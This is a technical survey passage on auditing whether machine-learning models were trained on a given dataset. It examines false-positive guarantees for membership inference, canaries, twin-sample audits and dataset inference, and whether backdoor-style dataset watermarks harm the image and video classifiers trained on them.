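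Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, begin by asking what the null hypothesis means. "The model did not train on $x$" covers endless possible training sets, including some with a near copy of $x$. They narrow it down with a thought experiment. The trainer collects a dataset that includes $x$, then tosses a coin to decide whether to remove $x$ before training. Call the dataset without it $D_0$. The audit computes a number $T(f, x)$ from the model $f$, such as its loss on $x$, and accuses if the number falls in some region $S$. The false positive rate is then

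$$\text{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D_0)}\left[\,T(f, x) \in S\,\right]$$

where the probability is over the randomness of training.

Researchers can estimate this probability in a laboratory by training many small models on data they chose themselves. An owner auditing a commercial model does not know $D_0$ or the training procedure. Even with that information, the owner would have to train the model many times, which is affordable for a bird classifier but prohibitively expensive for a large language model.

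Auditors of large models have therefore tended to vary the data instead of the model. They run the test on items that the model cannot have seen and count the false alarms. Zhang and colleagues show that this can fail even if the comparison items are well chosen. Suppose half of all models trained without $x$ have a loss of 0 on it, and the other half have a loss of 1. Every model has a loss of 1 on every other unseen item. If the owner accuses a model whenever its loss on $x$ is below 0.5, the actual false positive rate is 50%. The comparison items never trigger the test, so the owner estimates a rate of zero. A photograph of a heron would cause this kind of error if it were so typical that many classifiers were certain of it without having trained on it.

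### Comparing with data the model cannot have seen

Auditors rarely choose comparison items well. They often use items published after the model's training data was collected. A newspaper could compare the model's loss on its old articles with the loss on this month's. But new articles mention new people and events, so the model's loss on them may be higher even if it never trained on the old ones. According to Zhang and colleagues, the supposed training items in current benchmarks are easy to tell from the later ones even if the model trained on neither.

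Narrowing the time window helps with that problem. One group of researchers compared preprints posted in the month before the February 2023 cutoff of the language model OpenLLaMA with preprints from the month after, and simple classifiers could not tell the two sets apart. However, the method only works for items published just before the cutoff, and these are poor candidates for an audit. The developer may have last copied the website a year before the cutoff, so the training set could include older items but none of the tested ones. Recent items have also had little time to spread across the web, and models memorise repeated text best. Announced cutoff dates are also unreliable, since developers sometimes add later data.

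Another approach uses data that the owner never published. Maini and colleagues, who invented dataset inference, suggested that an author could compare a published text with its earlier drafts, treating the published version as a random pick from all the versions. But a final version usually differs from its drafts in quality and completeness, so the pick is not random. Zhang and colleagues think a more serious flaw is that publishing a text changes what other people write.

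In their example, J.K. Rowling draws Harry Potter's name at random from a list, so the book could just as well have been *Leo Osborne and the Philosopher's Stone*. (Leo and Osborne are about as common in Britain as Harry and Potter.) A company then trains a language model on data from which it has carefully removed every excerpt from the books. The model will still assign a much higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", because its training data includes encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan pages about Harry Potter. A test that compares the two versions of the book would therefore accuse the company, even though it did exactly what the owner wanted. To measure the false positive rate correctly, the owner would have to replace Harry with Leo everywhere on the web, change everything the name has influenced, and train the model again.

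Some authors sued OpenAI and cited ChatGPT's ability to summarise their books as evidence that it had been trained on them. A model that had read only the books' encyclopedia entries might also be able to summarise them.

### A bound from the owner's own random choice

Zhang and colleagues turn the sound idea in the draft comparison into a test. Before release, the owner draws an item $x$ uniformly at random from a set $\mathcal{X}$ of possible items. For example, a news site might add a random nine-digit number to each article, so $\mathcal{X}$ contains one billion numbers. Later, the owner computes the suspect model's loss on every member of $\mathcal{X}$, sorts the members from lowest loss to highest, and accuses the model if $x$ is among the first $k$.

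If the model is independent of the draw, the false positive rate is at most $k/|\mathcal{X}|$. The proof is short. Take any fixed model and sort $\mathcal{X}$ by its losses. At most $k$ members can be in the first $k$ places. The owner drew $x$ uniformly and the model had no influence from that draw, so the chance that $x$ is one of those members is at most $k/|\mathcal{X}|$. This is true of every model, so it is also true on average over all the models that the company might have trained:

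$$\text{FPR} = \mathbb{E}_{f}\left[\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{X}}\big(\text{rank}(f, x, \mathcal{X}) \le k\big)\right] \le \mathbb{E}_{f}\left[\frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}\right] = \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

With nine-digit numbers and $k = 1{,}000$, the limit is one in a million. An owner who cannot run a billion queries can rank the real number against a random sample of the others.

The proof does not depend on the architecture, the training data or the quality of the score. A badly chosen score makes the audit miss real use, but it cannot push the false positive rate above the limit. The proof also holds if a model happens to have an unusually low loss on one particular number, because the owner is very unlikely to have drawn that number. It does require that the draw is truly random and that it did not influence the model by any route other than the dataset. The name Harry Potter fails the second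 condition even if Rowling drew it at random, because a model can learn it from other sources.

### Canaries, keyed marks and twins

A canary meets both conditions almost by construction. The owner can hide the random string in the code of a web page, where crawlers will collect it but readers won't see it. Because nobody writes about a meaningless string, it reaches a model only through copies of the page. To keep the false positive rate at 1%, the owner accuses a model only if the real string ranks in the top 1% of all the strings the owner might have drawn.

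Marks that depend on a random key work in the same way, with the key as the random item. Kirchenbauer and colleagues compared the real key with a million unused ones, which is a rank test with $|\mathcal{X}|$ of about a million. Radioactive marks also work this way because their direction is random, but their test uses the known distribution of the cosine instead of a ranking.

Ordinary backdoor watermarks offer weaker protection against false accusations. DVBW's tiny p-values rule out only the possibility that the model seemed to respond to the white square because of which heron pictures the owner happened to send. They do not limit the share of innocent models that would respond to the square. An owner could fix this by drawing the pattern at random from a large family and ranking the model's response to it against its responses to patterns that nobody used.

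*A General Framework for Data-Use Auditing of ML Models* (Huang, Gong and Reiter, 2024) introduced the twin-sample audit, called ImgDup in DWBench. The owner makes two versions of each picture $x_i$, $x_i + \delta_i$ and $x_i - \delta_i$, where $\delta_i$ is a faint pattern that changes no pixel by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. The owner chooses the pattern to make the two versions as different as possible, as measured by a standard image network.

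In the rank test's terms, each picture has its own set $\mathcal{X}$ of two members, so a test on a single pair has a false positive rate of at least one half. The audit gets its evidence by counting how many of the $N$ pairs the published version wins.

Sending every pair to the model can be expensive, so Huang and colleagues let the owner test pairs in random order and stop early. That needs some care. With an ordinary test, an owner who checks the p-value after every pair and stops as soon as it falls below 5% will accuse far more than 5% of innocent companies, because chance fluctuations get many opportunities to cross the line. Huang and colleagues instead use a sequence of confidence intervals for the total number of wins, built so that the probability that any of them is ever wrong is at most $\alpha$. The owner accuses once the lower end of the interval reaches a threshold $T$. The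 false positive rate stays below $p$ if $\alpha < p$ and

$$\left(\frac{e^{\delta}}{(1+\delta)^{1+\delta}}\right)^{N/2} \le p - \alpha, \qquad \delta = \frac{2T}{N} - 1$$

An audit can accuse an innocent company in two ways, and the formula divides the permitted error between them. First, the published versions may win at least $T$ pairs by luck, and the left-hand side bounds the probability of this. Second, the owner may stop on a sample that misrepresents the total, which has probability at most $\alpha$. With 5,000 pairs, $p = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.025$, the threshold is about 2,640 wins, or 53% of the pairs. *Anytime-Valid Detection of Unauthorized Data Use in Authentication and Machine Learning Systems*, a Duke University dissertation, develops the same property, which lets the owner stop collecting evidence at any time and still have a provable limit on false detections.

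In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the audit made no false accusations in 20 trials in any setting. Without the theorem, this would be weak evidence, because a method with a 10% false positive rate would also make no errors in 20 trials about one time in eight.

The guarantee makes the audit somewhat less sensitive. When the suspect model returned only labels and the owner did not know the correct ones, the audit detected use of CIFAR-10 in 8 of 20 trials with 1% of the data marked, and in all 20 with 10% marked. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, marking 1% was enough for detection in all 20 trials. *Anonymity Unveiled* (2024), which introduces a competing method, reports 100% detection with 1% of the data marked but 20% with 0.1% marked. With labels alone, detection at 0.1% fell to 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate the test allows.

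A twin-sample audit can also detect copies. If a blogger reposts the published version of a heron picture and a company trains on the blog, the audit may accuse the company even though it never visited the photographers' site. Most owners would probably call that a correct verdict, since the company did train on their picture. The accusation is harder to defend if the licence allowed the blogger to pass the picture on.

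### Audits that leave the data unchanged

An owner who published all their data years ago has no random draw to rely on. Dataset inference was designed for such owners, but it has a documented problem with false positives.

The version for image classifiers compares distances to the decision boundary indirectly, through a small scoring network. The owner first trains its own model, then trains the network to tell the owner's pictures from public ones by their distances in that model. The owner then measures the distances in the suspect model and tests whether the network scores the owner's pictures higher than the public ones.

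Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, first analyse a simple linear classifier, the setting in which the method's inventors had proved that it works. Each sample consists of a few informative numbers and $D$ numbers of pure noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Training partly fits the noise, so training samples end up further from the boundary than fresh ones, by $D\sigma^2$ on average. The best threshold is halfway, at $D\sigma^2/2$. For an innocent model the true difference is zero, but an owner who tests $k$ samples measures it with a standard deviation of $\sigma^2\sqrt{2mD/k}$, where $m$ is the size of the training set. Dividing the threshold by this standard deviation gives

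$$\text{FPR} = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{kD}}{2\sqrt{2m}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $D = 10$ and 50,000 training samples, the false positive rate is 49% if the owner tests ten samples, and still 31% if it tests 10,000. More noise dimensions would lower the rate, but they ruin the classifier. In the case that Szyller and colleagues study, where the informative part of the data is weak, a model with $D = 1{,}000$ can be right at most 62% of the time.

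They also prove a result for neural networks: with probability at least one half, two networks trained on different samples from the same distribution put any given picture at nearly the same average distance from their boundaries. The bound on the difference tends to be loose for real networks, so their experiment is more convincing. They split the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10 into two random halves, gave one to the owner, and trained an independent model on the other. With ten of the owner's pictures, dataset inference gave a p-value of about $10^{-18}$ for the owner's own model and about $10^{-8}$ for the independent one. On CIFAR-100 the independent model's p-value was about 0.01. Testing up to 100 pictures strengthened the false accusation. More data would have corrected an unlucky choice of pictures, so the test was picking up a systematic difference unrelated to the use of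 the owner's data. A larger scoring network and more varied data to train it on did not remove the problem.

The original experiments did not reveal this because their innocent model was trained on the same public pictures that the owner used for comparison. It therefore responded to those pictures as training data and to the owner's pictures as new data. A real innocent company would have trained its model on neither set.

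In DATABench, Shao and colleagues ran the audits on unused data with no attack. Dataset inference returned a p-value of 0.01. A valid test returns a p-value that low about once in a hundred tries, so this result means little by itself, but it fits what Szyller and colleagues found in repeated runs. Basic membership inference gave an average score of 0.54 on the unused data and only 0.62 on data the model had trained on. Any score above 0.5 counts as a sign of training, but nobody chose that threshold to give a particular false positive rate.

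Defenders of dataset inference can reply that it was meant for private data from a distribution that no competitor has access to. Under that condition, the innocent model in the experiment could not exist. Szyller and colleagues accept that the method might work in that case but doubt that owners can count on it. Two banks may buy synthetic customer records from the same vendor, for instance. Owners of bird photographs can count on it even less, because anyone can photograph the same species.

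Owners who have not yet published have a better option. Suppose the photographers shuffle 55,000 pictures, release 50,000 and keep the other 5,000 secret. For a model that trained on none of them, the released pictures are a random selection from the whole. The photographers can therefore use a rank test, comparing the gap in scores between the two groups with the gaps that thousands of other random splits would have given. They have to train any scoring network on separate pictures, and the test can still mislead if people copied or imitated the released ones. Otherwise the bound on false accusations holds even though the pictures were never altered, because chance decided before release which ones to publish.

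### Close neighbours and borrowed guarantees

Membership inference on single samples faces a more basic challenge. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, imagine a trial in which an auditor shows the judge pictures that a company supposedly trained on, and evidence that the test has a low false positive rate over a whole dataset. The company responds with closely similar pictures that were certainly not in its training set, perhaps because they are newer than the model. The test flags many of these too. In Rezaei and Liu's experiments, the false positive rate on such pictures was up to several thousand times higher than on the whole dataset.

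Rezaei and Liu compare this with forensic science. In older studies of firearm matching, the gun that had fired the bullet was always among the candidates, and examiners made false matches 0.02% of the time. In a later study without that guarantee, the rate was 1.5%. Rezaei and Liu conclude that membership inference can show that a model has memorised a certain kind of picture, but not which pictures it learned from. They think it is suitable for deciding where to investigate, but too weak to convict anyone by itself. For the photographers, the pictures most likely to lead to a false accusation are those that someone else took at the same pond on the same morning.

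Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025) add formal guarantees to membership inference in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*. They score each tested sample by how much it resembles data outside the training set, and rank it among samples known to be outside. Its p-value is its position in that ranking, counted from the most suspicious end. They prove that a sample from outside the training set gets a p-value of $\alpha$ or less with probability at most $\alpha$ if it is exchangeable with the comparison samples, meaning that any order of the samples is equally likely. The reasoning is the same as for the rank bound, but the owner of a canary creates the randomness by drawing the string, whereas Zhao and colleagues have to assume it. The guarantee doesn't cover an owner whose comparison pictures come from a different year or camera than the tested ones.

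They also control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of accusations that are wrong. In one experiment, half of the tested samples were from outside the training set, and the measured rate was 0.145 against a target of 0.15. But a stricter version of their theorem limits the rate to the target multiplied by the share of outside samples, which here is 0.075, and the measured rate was almost twice that. One possible cause is that the comparison scores came from substitute models that the researchers trained, while the tested scores came from the target model. Scores from different models may not be exchangeable, even if the samples are perfectly matched.

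*DataGuard*, presented at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, also leaves the data unchanged. It compares the owner's dataset with auxiliary data from outside the training set, using a statistical test that combines several measures. It reportedly detected both full and partial use of a dataset without any false positives. That is a better record than dataset inference has, but it covers only the models and datasets tested. When a company's training set is unknown, the result still depends heavily on how well the auxiliary data matches the owner's.

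Generative models can also be audited without marks. If a short prompt makes the model reproduce a long passage word for word, the match is very unlikely to be chance. Zhang and colleagues estimate the false positive rate as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of passages that could plausibly have followed them. Nobody can count the plausible passages, but for several sentences of ordinary prose the number is enormous. The passage might still have reached the model through a quotation on another site. A bird classifier only outputs species names, so the photographers can't use this method.

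### Several owners in one training set

Most tests assume that a model that never saw the owner's data contains no marks. But a model trained on data from all over the web may contain the marks of many other owners, and an owner whose data the company never used could mistake one of those marks for its own.

In DWBench, Ren and colleagues trained models on data from one, two or five owners, then ran the audit for another owner whose marked data was not used in training. They set the threshold so that 5% of samples would pass it on an unmarked model. The table shows the share of samples that passed for some of the methods. The last three methods mark data for image generators.

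| Method | Marks of the five owners | Uninvolved owner, one owner in training | Uninvolved owner, five in training | The five owners themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBWP | Same method | 6.9% | 84.7% | 87.5% |
| LBConsist | Same method | 8.9% | 13.2% | 71.6% |
| DVBW | Same method | 7.5% | 2.8% | 92.8% |
| ImgDup | Same method | 5.3% | 4.3% | 6.6% |
| SleepAgent | Different methods | 4.9% | 34.5% | 0.1% |
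| EnTruth | Same method | 6.7% | 54.7% | 59.6% |
| DwtWM | Same method | 6.5% | 44.7% | 41.7% |
| AdvWM | Same method | 0.1% | 43.3% | 90.4% |

With UBWP, the backdoor without a fixed target label, an uninvolved owner got almost the same result as the five owners whose data was used. Ren and colleagues suspect that the model learns what the five patterns have in common and responds to any similar pattern. When the owners used different methods, UBWP's false alarm rate stayed at or below 21%, but SleepAgent's rose to 34.5%, far above its result for the owner whose data was in the training set. These rates are for single samples, so they do not measure how often the complete audit would have ended in an accusation. Still, an uninvolved owner who sees 84.7% where an unmarked model would give 5% has good reason to conclude that the model was trained on its data.

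Ranking would prevent this. If the uninvolved owner drew its pattern at random and compared it with 999 unused patterns, the model would react to all of them, and the owner's pattern would rank first only one time in a thousand. But the real owners' patterns would also struggle to stand out, at 87.5% against a background of about 85%, so ranking would turn most of the false accusations into missed detections. That is the better mistake, but the method would still be useless with five owners.

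Twin-sample audits don't have this weakness, because other people's marks are independent of the owner's coin tosses. Huang and colleagues gave several owners 5,000 pictures each from CIFAR-100 and had each one test at a 5% limit. Every owner detected the use of its data in every trial, while radioactive marks did worse as owners were added.

A dataset can carry several marks, for example when each distributor in a chain adds its own before passing the dataset on. In Ren and colleagues' tests on classifiers, the order of the marks mattered greatly for some pairs. The share of DVBW samples that passed was 91% when DVBW was added after SleepAgent and 6% when it was added before. But in nearly a third of the cases, a mark gave a weaker signal when it was added later. Most of the damage is missed detections, but results for one pair of generator marks suggest that false accusations may also be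 possible. DwtWM's detector passed 81% of samples when DwtWM was the only mark, and 100% when the data also carried EnTruth's mark, in either order. Ren and colleagues think EnTruth's mark may contain the DwtWM signal. If so, someone who marked nothing could run DwtWM's test on a model containing EnTruth's mark and get a positive result.

### Many models, many owners

A 5% limit applies to one test. If the photographers audit 20 innocent classifiers and the results are independent, the probability of at least one false accusation is

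$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

The simplest correction is to divide the limit by the number of tests. At 0.25% per test, the probability of any false accusation across the 20 tests is at most 5%. With the 20 twin pairs from the earlier example, the published version would have to win 17 pairs instead of 15, and the chance of catching a company that did use the pictures would fall from 80% to 41%. With 100 pairs the correction changes nothing, because the earlier threshold of 65 wins already meets the 0.25% limit.

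Independence is a doubtful assumption here, because the owner tosses the coins only once and uses the results for every model. Suppose all 20 companies built their classifiers on the same pre-trained network. That network might happen to do better on certain versions of the pictures, and if the coin tosses put most of those versions online, the audit would accuse all 20 companies. Kirchenbauer and colleagues saw something similar when one of their two keys scored high on several models that had never been exposed to it. Dividing the limit by 20 still works, since it does not require independence, but the owner should not treat positive results on all 20 models as 20 separate pieces of evidence.

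An owner who expects to find many users of its data might prefer to control the false discovery rate. The usual procedure, which Zhao and colleagues apply to single samples, sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with a strict limit, the next with a limit twice as high, and so on. For the 200 bird classifiers on the market and a target of 5%, the limit is 0.00025 for the smallest p-value and 0.0025 for the tenth smallest. The owner finds the largest p-value that meets its limit, then accuses that company and every company with a smaller p-value. On average, at most 5% of its accusations will be wrong, as long as the tests don't depend on each other in certain ways.

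None of this protects a company from many separate owners. If 1,000 owners audit an innocent model at 5% each, the company should expect about 50 accusations, even though every owner stayed within its limit. The owners can't divide the limit by the number of tests, because none of them knows how many others are testing. Anyone judging such a claim would have to demand a much lower rate from the start. To keep the chance of even one false accusation among 1,000 owners at 5%, each owner needs a limit of 0.005%. With 20 twin pairs, a model would have to win 19 to be accused, and only 7% of guilty models would. More than 99% would reach the 70 wins needed with 100 pairs.

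## Does marking a dataset harm the models trained on it?

Owners mostly publish datasets so that people will use them. Users who keep to the licence get the same marked files as the company that breaks it, and fidelity measures what the marks cost them. It is the difference in performance between models trained on the published data $\hat{D}$ and models of the same kind trained on the original data $D$:

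$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{Perf}(\text{Train}(\hat{D}))\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\text{Perf}(\text{Train}(D))\right]$$

The averages are over the randomness of training, and a negative $\Delta$ means the marks harmed the models. A non-intrusive audit has perfect fidelity by construction, though users may still be worse off if the owner holds samples back for the test.

### What to measure

Researchers usually measure harm to a classifier by the drop in its accuracy on unmarked test pictures. Small drops are hard to establish because accuracy varies between training runs even on identical data. For video classifiers, Yuan and colleagues put this variation at 1 to 2 percentage points. If the standard deviation is one point, a dataset owner would need about 32 training runs on each of the marked and unmarked versions for a half-point drop to equal two standard errors.

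Image generators have no right answers to count, so researchers use the *Fréchet Inception Distance* (FID). They pass real and generated pictures through a standard image network and summarise the features of each set by a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The distance between the real set $r$ and the generated set $g$ is

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

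Lower is better. The mark's cost is the rise in FID when the generator trains on marked pictures instead of the originals.

Text needs two checks, especially if the owner marks it by rewriting whole documents. The first is to compare the meaning of the original and rewritten passages, using lists of numbers that a language model produces from each. A passage can score well even if the rewriting changed a date or a dose. The second is to train models on each version and compare their scores on tasks such as answering questions.

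All of these are averages, and an average can hide a serious drop in performance on a small part of the data. Suppose the bird archive covers 200 equally common species, and a mark cuts the classifier's accuracy on magpies alone from 90% to 45%. Overall accuracy falls by about 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from the normal variation between training runs. An average can also hide damage to rare cases within a species, such as chicks or birds in moult.

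Some marks concentrate on one class. Label-Consistent, the clean-label backdoor that DWBench lists as LBConsist, can only alter pictures that already belong to its target class. *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2022) marked 10% of CIFAR-10 with it, which meant altering every training picture in one of the ten classes. Accuracy fell from 92.5% to 82.9%, about as much as if the model had stopped recognising that class altogether and was otherwise unharmed. The paper does not report accuracy by class, so this is only a possible explanation.

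### How much accuracy do marks cost?

Li and colleagues compared models trained on marked data with one trained on unmarked data, marking 10% of the data in nearly every case. Shao and colleagues also report accuracy with and without marks, on CIFAR-10 and on 100 classes of ImageNet. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Mark | CIFAR-10 (Li) | ImageNet, 50 classes (Li) | CIFAR-10 (Shao) | ImageNet, 100 classes (Shao) |
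|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted backdoor, labels changed | −1.0 | −1.7 | −1.0 | −0.9 |
| Untargeted backdoor, labels changed (UBW-P) | −1.9 | −4.7 | −0.3 | −1.3 |
| Untargeted backdoor, clean-label (UBW-C) | −5.5 | −7.7 | −4.5 | −1.5 (not detected) |
| Sleeper Agent (SleepAgent in DWBench), clean-label | −6.5 | −10.4 | | |
| Label-Consistent, clean-label | −9.6 | −4.9 | | |
| Domain watermark | | | −0.7 | −0.9 (not detected) |
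| Twin samples | | | −0.4 | +0.9 |

Clean-label backdoors reduce accuracy more here than backdoors that change the labels, even though a wrong label seems like the worse defect. A model can easily learn to link a white square to a wrong label as a rule separate from how it recognises birds. A clean-label backdoor keeps the correct label, so it has to distort the picture itself until the model learns something unusual from it.

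The 0.9-point gain for twin samples is almost certainly chance, so the other differences of about a point in that column mean little. In two cells the mark reduced accuracy only slightly, but the audit also failed to detect it. A mark that the model never learned will often look harmless, so fidelity figures need to be reported with detection rates.

Results also vary greatly between set-ups. In *Domain Watermark*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) marked CIFAR-10 with Label-Consistent at the same 10% rate but used a different network, and the model still reached 91.6% accuracy. An owner therefore can't use the loss measured on one architecture to predict the loss in the models its licensees will train.

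### The planted behaviour

Besides lowering a model's accuracy, marking a dataset can do harm because other people can exploit the behaviour that the owner planted for the audit. Suppose a customs office uses the bird service to check photographs of imported birds. A smuggler who knows about the white square could add it to a picture of a protected parrot so that the service reports a magpie.

With a targeted backdoor, an attacker who adds the pattern to a picture can predict the model's answer. Li and colleagues saw this as the main danger and designed *untargeted* watermarks, which scatter the model's answers over many labels. In the simpler version, UBW-P, the owner adds the pattern to some pictures and gives each a random label, so the model can't learn a single response to the pattern. To audit a model, the owner tests whether adding the pattern sharply lowers its confidence in the correct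 label. On CIFAR-10, confidence fell by 0.76 on average, with a p-value of $10^{-36}$.

UBW-C keeps the labels correct. The owner searches for small changes to the training pictures that will make a model trained on them give wrong and uncertain predictions for new pictures altered in the same way. The owner must retrain a model repeatedly during the search, because the effect of a change only appears after training.

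Li and colleagues measure the scatter by taking all marked test pictures of one true class, calculating the entropy of the labels the model gives them, and averaging over the classes. Entropy is zero if every picture gets the same label, and for ten classes it can't exceed 2.30 in natural units. The score was 0 for an ordinary square-patch backdoor, 2.25 for UBW-P and 1.26 for UBW-C. On this evidence, UBW-P stops an outsider from choosing the model's answer.

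Scattering the wrong answers doesn't stop an outsider from causing one. UBW-P models misclassified 92% of marked CIFAR-10 pictures, and UBW-C models 90%. Either model would let the smuggler succeed, since any answer other than "protected parrot" gets the bird through. Scattering helps against someone who needs a particular label, such as an intruder who needs a face-recognition lock to identify them as a specific employee. Li and colleagues show only that their marks are less useful to some attackers, though they call the marks harmless.

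### Marks that make the model right

Guo and colleagues argue that no backdoor can be harmless, because the audit depends on the model misclassifying pictures that an ordinary model gets right. Their domain watermark instead relies on the model correctly classifying some pictures that an ordinary model gets wrong.

The owner first needs a style of image that ordinary classifiers can't classify correctly. Guo and colleagues train a small network to redraw pictures so that their features share as little as possible with the originals' features, while still showing the same class of object. They train a classifier against this network to classify images in both styles, which pushes the network towards styles that are hard to learn.

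The owner slightly changes ordinary pictures, keeping their correct labels, so that training on them moves the model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on the redrawn pictures would. Publishing the redrawn pictures themselves would also work, but they look strange and a trainer could remove them. A further term in the optimisation penalises improvement on *other* odd styles, because general robustness wouldn't show that the model was trained on this dataset. The term stops having any effect once the model is as bad at those styles as an unmarked one, so it doesn't reward making the model any worse.

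To audit a model, the owner sends it pictures in both styles and tests whether it is nearly as confident in the right label for the odd versions as for the normal ones. On CIFAR-10, the confidence gap was 0.04 for a model trained on the marked data and about 0.80 for one that wasn't.

Guo and colleagues also give a definition of harm. Let $\text{err}(M)$ be the share of the audit pictures to which a model $M$ gives a label other than the true one. If $\hat{C}$ is a model trained on the marked data and $C$ one trained on the original, then the harmful degree $H$ and the relative harmful degree $\hat{H}$ are

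$$H = \text{err}(\hat{C}), \qquad \hat{H} = \text{err}(\hat{C}) - \text{err}(C)$$

so $\hat{H}$ is the part of the marked model's error rate that the marking caused. On CIFAR-10, $H$ was 1.00 for a square-patch backdoor, 0.85 for UBW-P, 0.89 for UBW-C and 0.10 for the domain watermark. Its $\hat{H}$ was −0.77, so the marking *removed* errors on 77% of the audit pictures. A smuggler who got hold of the transforming network would gain almost nothing, because the marked model is about as accurate on redrawn pictures as on ordinary ones.

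The domain watermark is designed to be harmless, but this weakens its signal. A model can hardly do better on the odd pictures than on normal ones, so the watermark success rate can't rise much above the model's ordinary accuracy. The success rate was 90% on CIFAR-10 but only 58% on TinyImageNet, where the square-patch backdoor still reached 100%. Guo and colleagues call this loss an unavoidable sacrifice. Shao and colleagues got 67% on CIFAR-10 and 0% with a transformer-based model on ImageNet, so the audit failed to detect the mark there. The domain watermark has the best argument for harmlessness of any mark so far, but an owner can't rely on it to work with a modern network.

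### HoneyImage: altering the hardest pictures

*HoneyImage* (Zhu, Han and Yang, 2025) is based on honeytokens, fake records that a company plants in its database so that any use of them reveals a break-in. The marked pictures are real and correctly labelled, but the owner chooses and alters them so that a model's loss on them depends heavily on whether it was trained on them.

1. The owner splits the dataset in half, trains a model on each half, and scores every picture by the loss of the model that didn't see it.
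2. The pictures with the highest loss become the candidates. These are typically ambiguous examples or ones with rare features.
3. The owner trains one model without the candidates and another with them, then changes each candidate's pixels slightly to widen the gap between the two models' losses. It retrains the second model and repeats this 20 times.
4. To audit a suspect model, the owner compares its loss on each altered picture with the loss of the model trained without them. If the suspect's loss is much lower, it has probably seen the picture.

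For most randomly chosen pictures from ISIC, a collection of skin-lesion photographs, the loss differed by 0.0001 to 0.1 depending on whether the model had trained on them. For the altered pictures, the difference was typically 1 to 10.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on four datasets. On ISIC, a single altered picture gave the right verdict for 81% of models that had trained on it and 87% of those that hadn't. The AUC was 0.89, against 0.85 for a square-patch backdoor and at most 0.68 for three kinds of membership inference. On scans of abdominal organs, the backdoor did better, with an AUC of 0.999 against 0.91. A false positive rate of 13% is too high to accuse anyone on the basis of one picture, but the owner of the ISIC data would have 100 such pictures. On average, about 81 of them would give a positive verdict for a model that used the data, compared with 13 for one that didn't,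 so a rule based on the count could separate the two easily. Zhu and colleagues did not test such a rule.

They mark 1% of each collection, but in their experiments the owner holds only a third of it. The rest is public data that the trainer may use freely, so 3% of the owner's data is marked.

Zhu and colleagues' evidence for harmlessness is weaker than their evidence for detection. They define harmlessness as a model's accuracy on the altered pictures after training on them, which is 1 minus Guo and colleagues' harmful degree. On ISIC, HoneyImage scored 98.8% and the square-patch backdoor 1%. The backdoor's score only shows that the model learned the planted label, as intended, though Zhu and colleagues interpret it as a severe loss of accuracy. HoneyImage's score probably reflects memorisation, because the altered pictures are the hardest ones and the same type of network has an overall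 accuracy of 82% on ISIC. A licensee would want to know how accurate a model is on ordinary test pictures when trained with and without the marks, but the main experiments do not make that comparison.

It also matters which pictures the owner marks. If the hardest skin lesions are rare or unusual cancers, the owner is altering the examples that are most important for a diagnostic model to learn from. The changes are tiny and may have no effect, but average accuracy would not reveal any harm they caused.

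### VICTOR: noise in video

VICTOR, the video audit by Yuan and colleagues, avoids backdoors because outsiders might exploit them. The owner adds Perlin noise, a smooth random texture from computer graphics, to every frame of a clip and keeps the label correct. A video classifier usually uses only a sample of frames, and the owner doesn't know which, so changing only some frames could miss the ones it uses.

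The owner trains its own model and finds the clips for which the noise lowers that model's confidence most. It then randomly draws two groups from these clips. It publishes the first group with noise, keeping the originals secret, and publishes the second, the reference group, unchanged. To audit a model, the owner sends it the original and noisy versions of every clip in both groups. If the model didn't train on the data, the noise should lower its confidence about equally in both groups. If it did, it has learned the noisy versions of the first group, so the noise should lower its confidence less there.

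With 1% of clips marked, VICTOR made no errors on two small datasets with three types of network. Each of the six combinations of dataset and network involved ten models trained on marked data and 100 checks of models not trained on it. The twin-sample audit, applied frame by frame at the same marking rate, detected use in 40% of trials in one combination and never in the other five.

| Dataset | Network | Change in accuracy with VICTOR (points) |
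|---|---|---|
| HMDB-51 (nearly 7,000 clips) | I3D | −2.0 |
| | SlowFast | −4.2 |
| | TSM | −3.2 |
| UCF-101 (over 13,000 clips) | I3D | −2.1 |
| | SlowFast | −1.2 |
| | TSM | −1.1 |
| SSv2 (over 160,000 clips) | TimeSformer | −0.3 |

Most of the UCF-101 losses are within the variation that Yuan and colleagues expect from retraining alone. But all seven changes are losses. If the marks had no effect and the comparisons were independent, that would happen only once in 128 times, so the marks probably do some harm. The loss on HMDB-51 is harder to explain. The protected part of that dataset is so small that 1% is about 20 clips, and it's hard to see how faint noise in 20 correctly labelled clips could cause a four-point loss. SlowFast started from random weights, which makes its training less stable, so part of the loss may be due to chance.

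People who train on a dataset marked with VICTOR get slightly less accurate models, at least when the dataset is small, and never receive the original versions of the marked clips. The owner's detection is less effective when a service returns only labels.

### Is "harmless" shown or only asserted?

A mark can harm a model even when every label is correct, because the harm depends on what the model learns from the altered pictures. Yuan and colleagues keep every label correct to prevent side effects, and Zhu and colleagues also emphasise that they don't change the labels. But every label in UBW-C's training data is correct too, and the resulting models still misclassify 90% of marked pictures.

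For VICTOR, a direct test would be to add the same kind of noise to new clips and compare the errors of marked and unmarked models. Yuan and colleagues report only the change in accuracy, the true and false positive rates, and a combined score. The result of the test would probably be favourable, because training on noisy clips with correct labels should make a model less sensitive to the noise. An outsider would find HoneyImage's marks even harder to exploit, because the owner optimises the changes to each picture separately, which leaves no common pattern to copy. There is good reason to expect no planted behaviour from either method, but this is inferred from how the methods work rather than measured.

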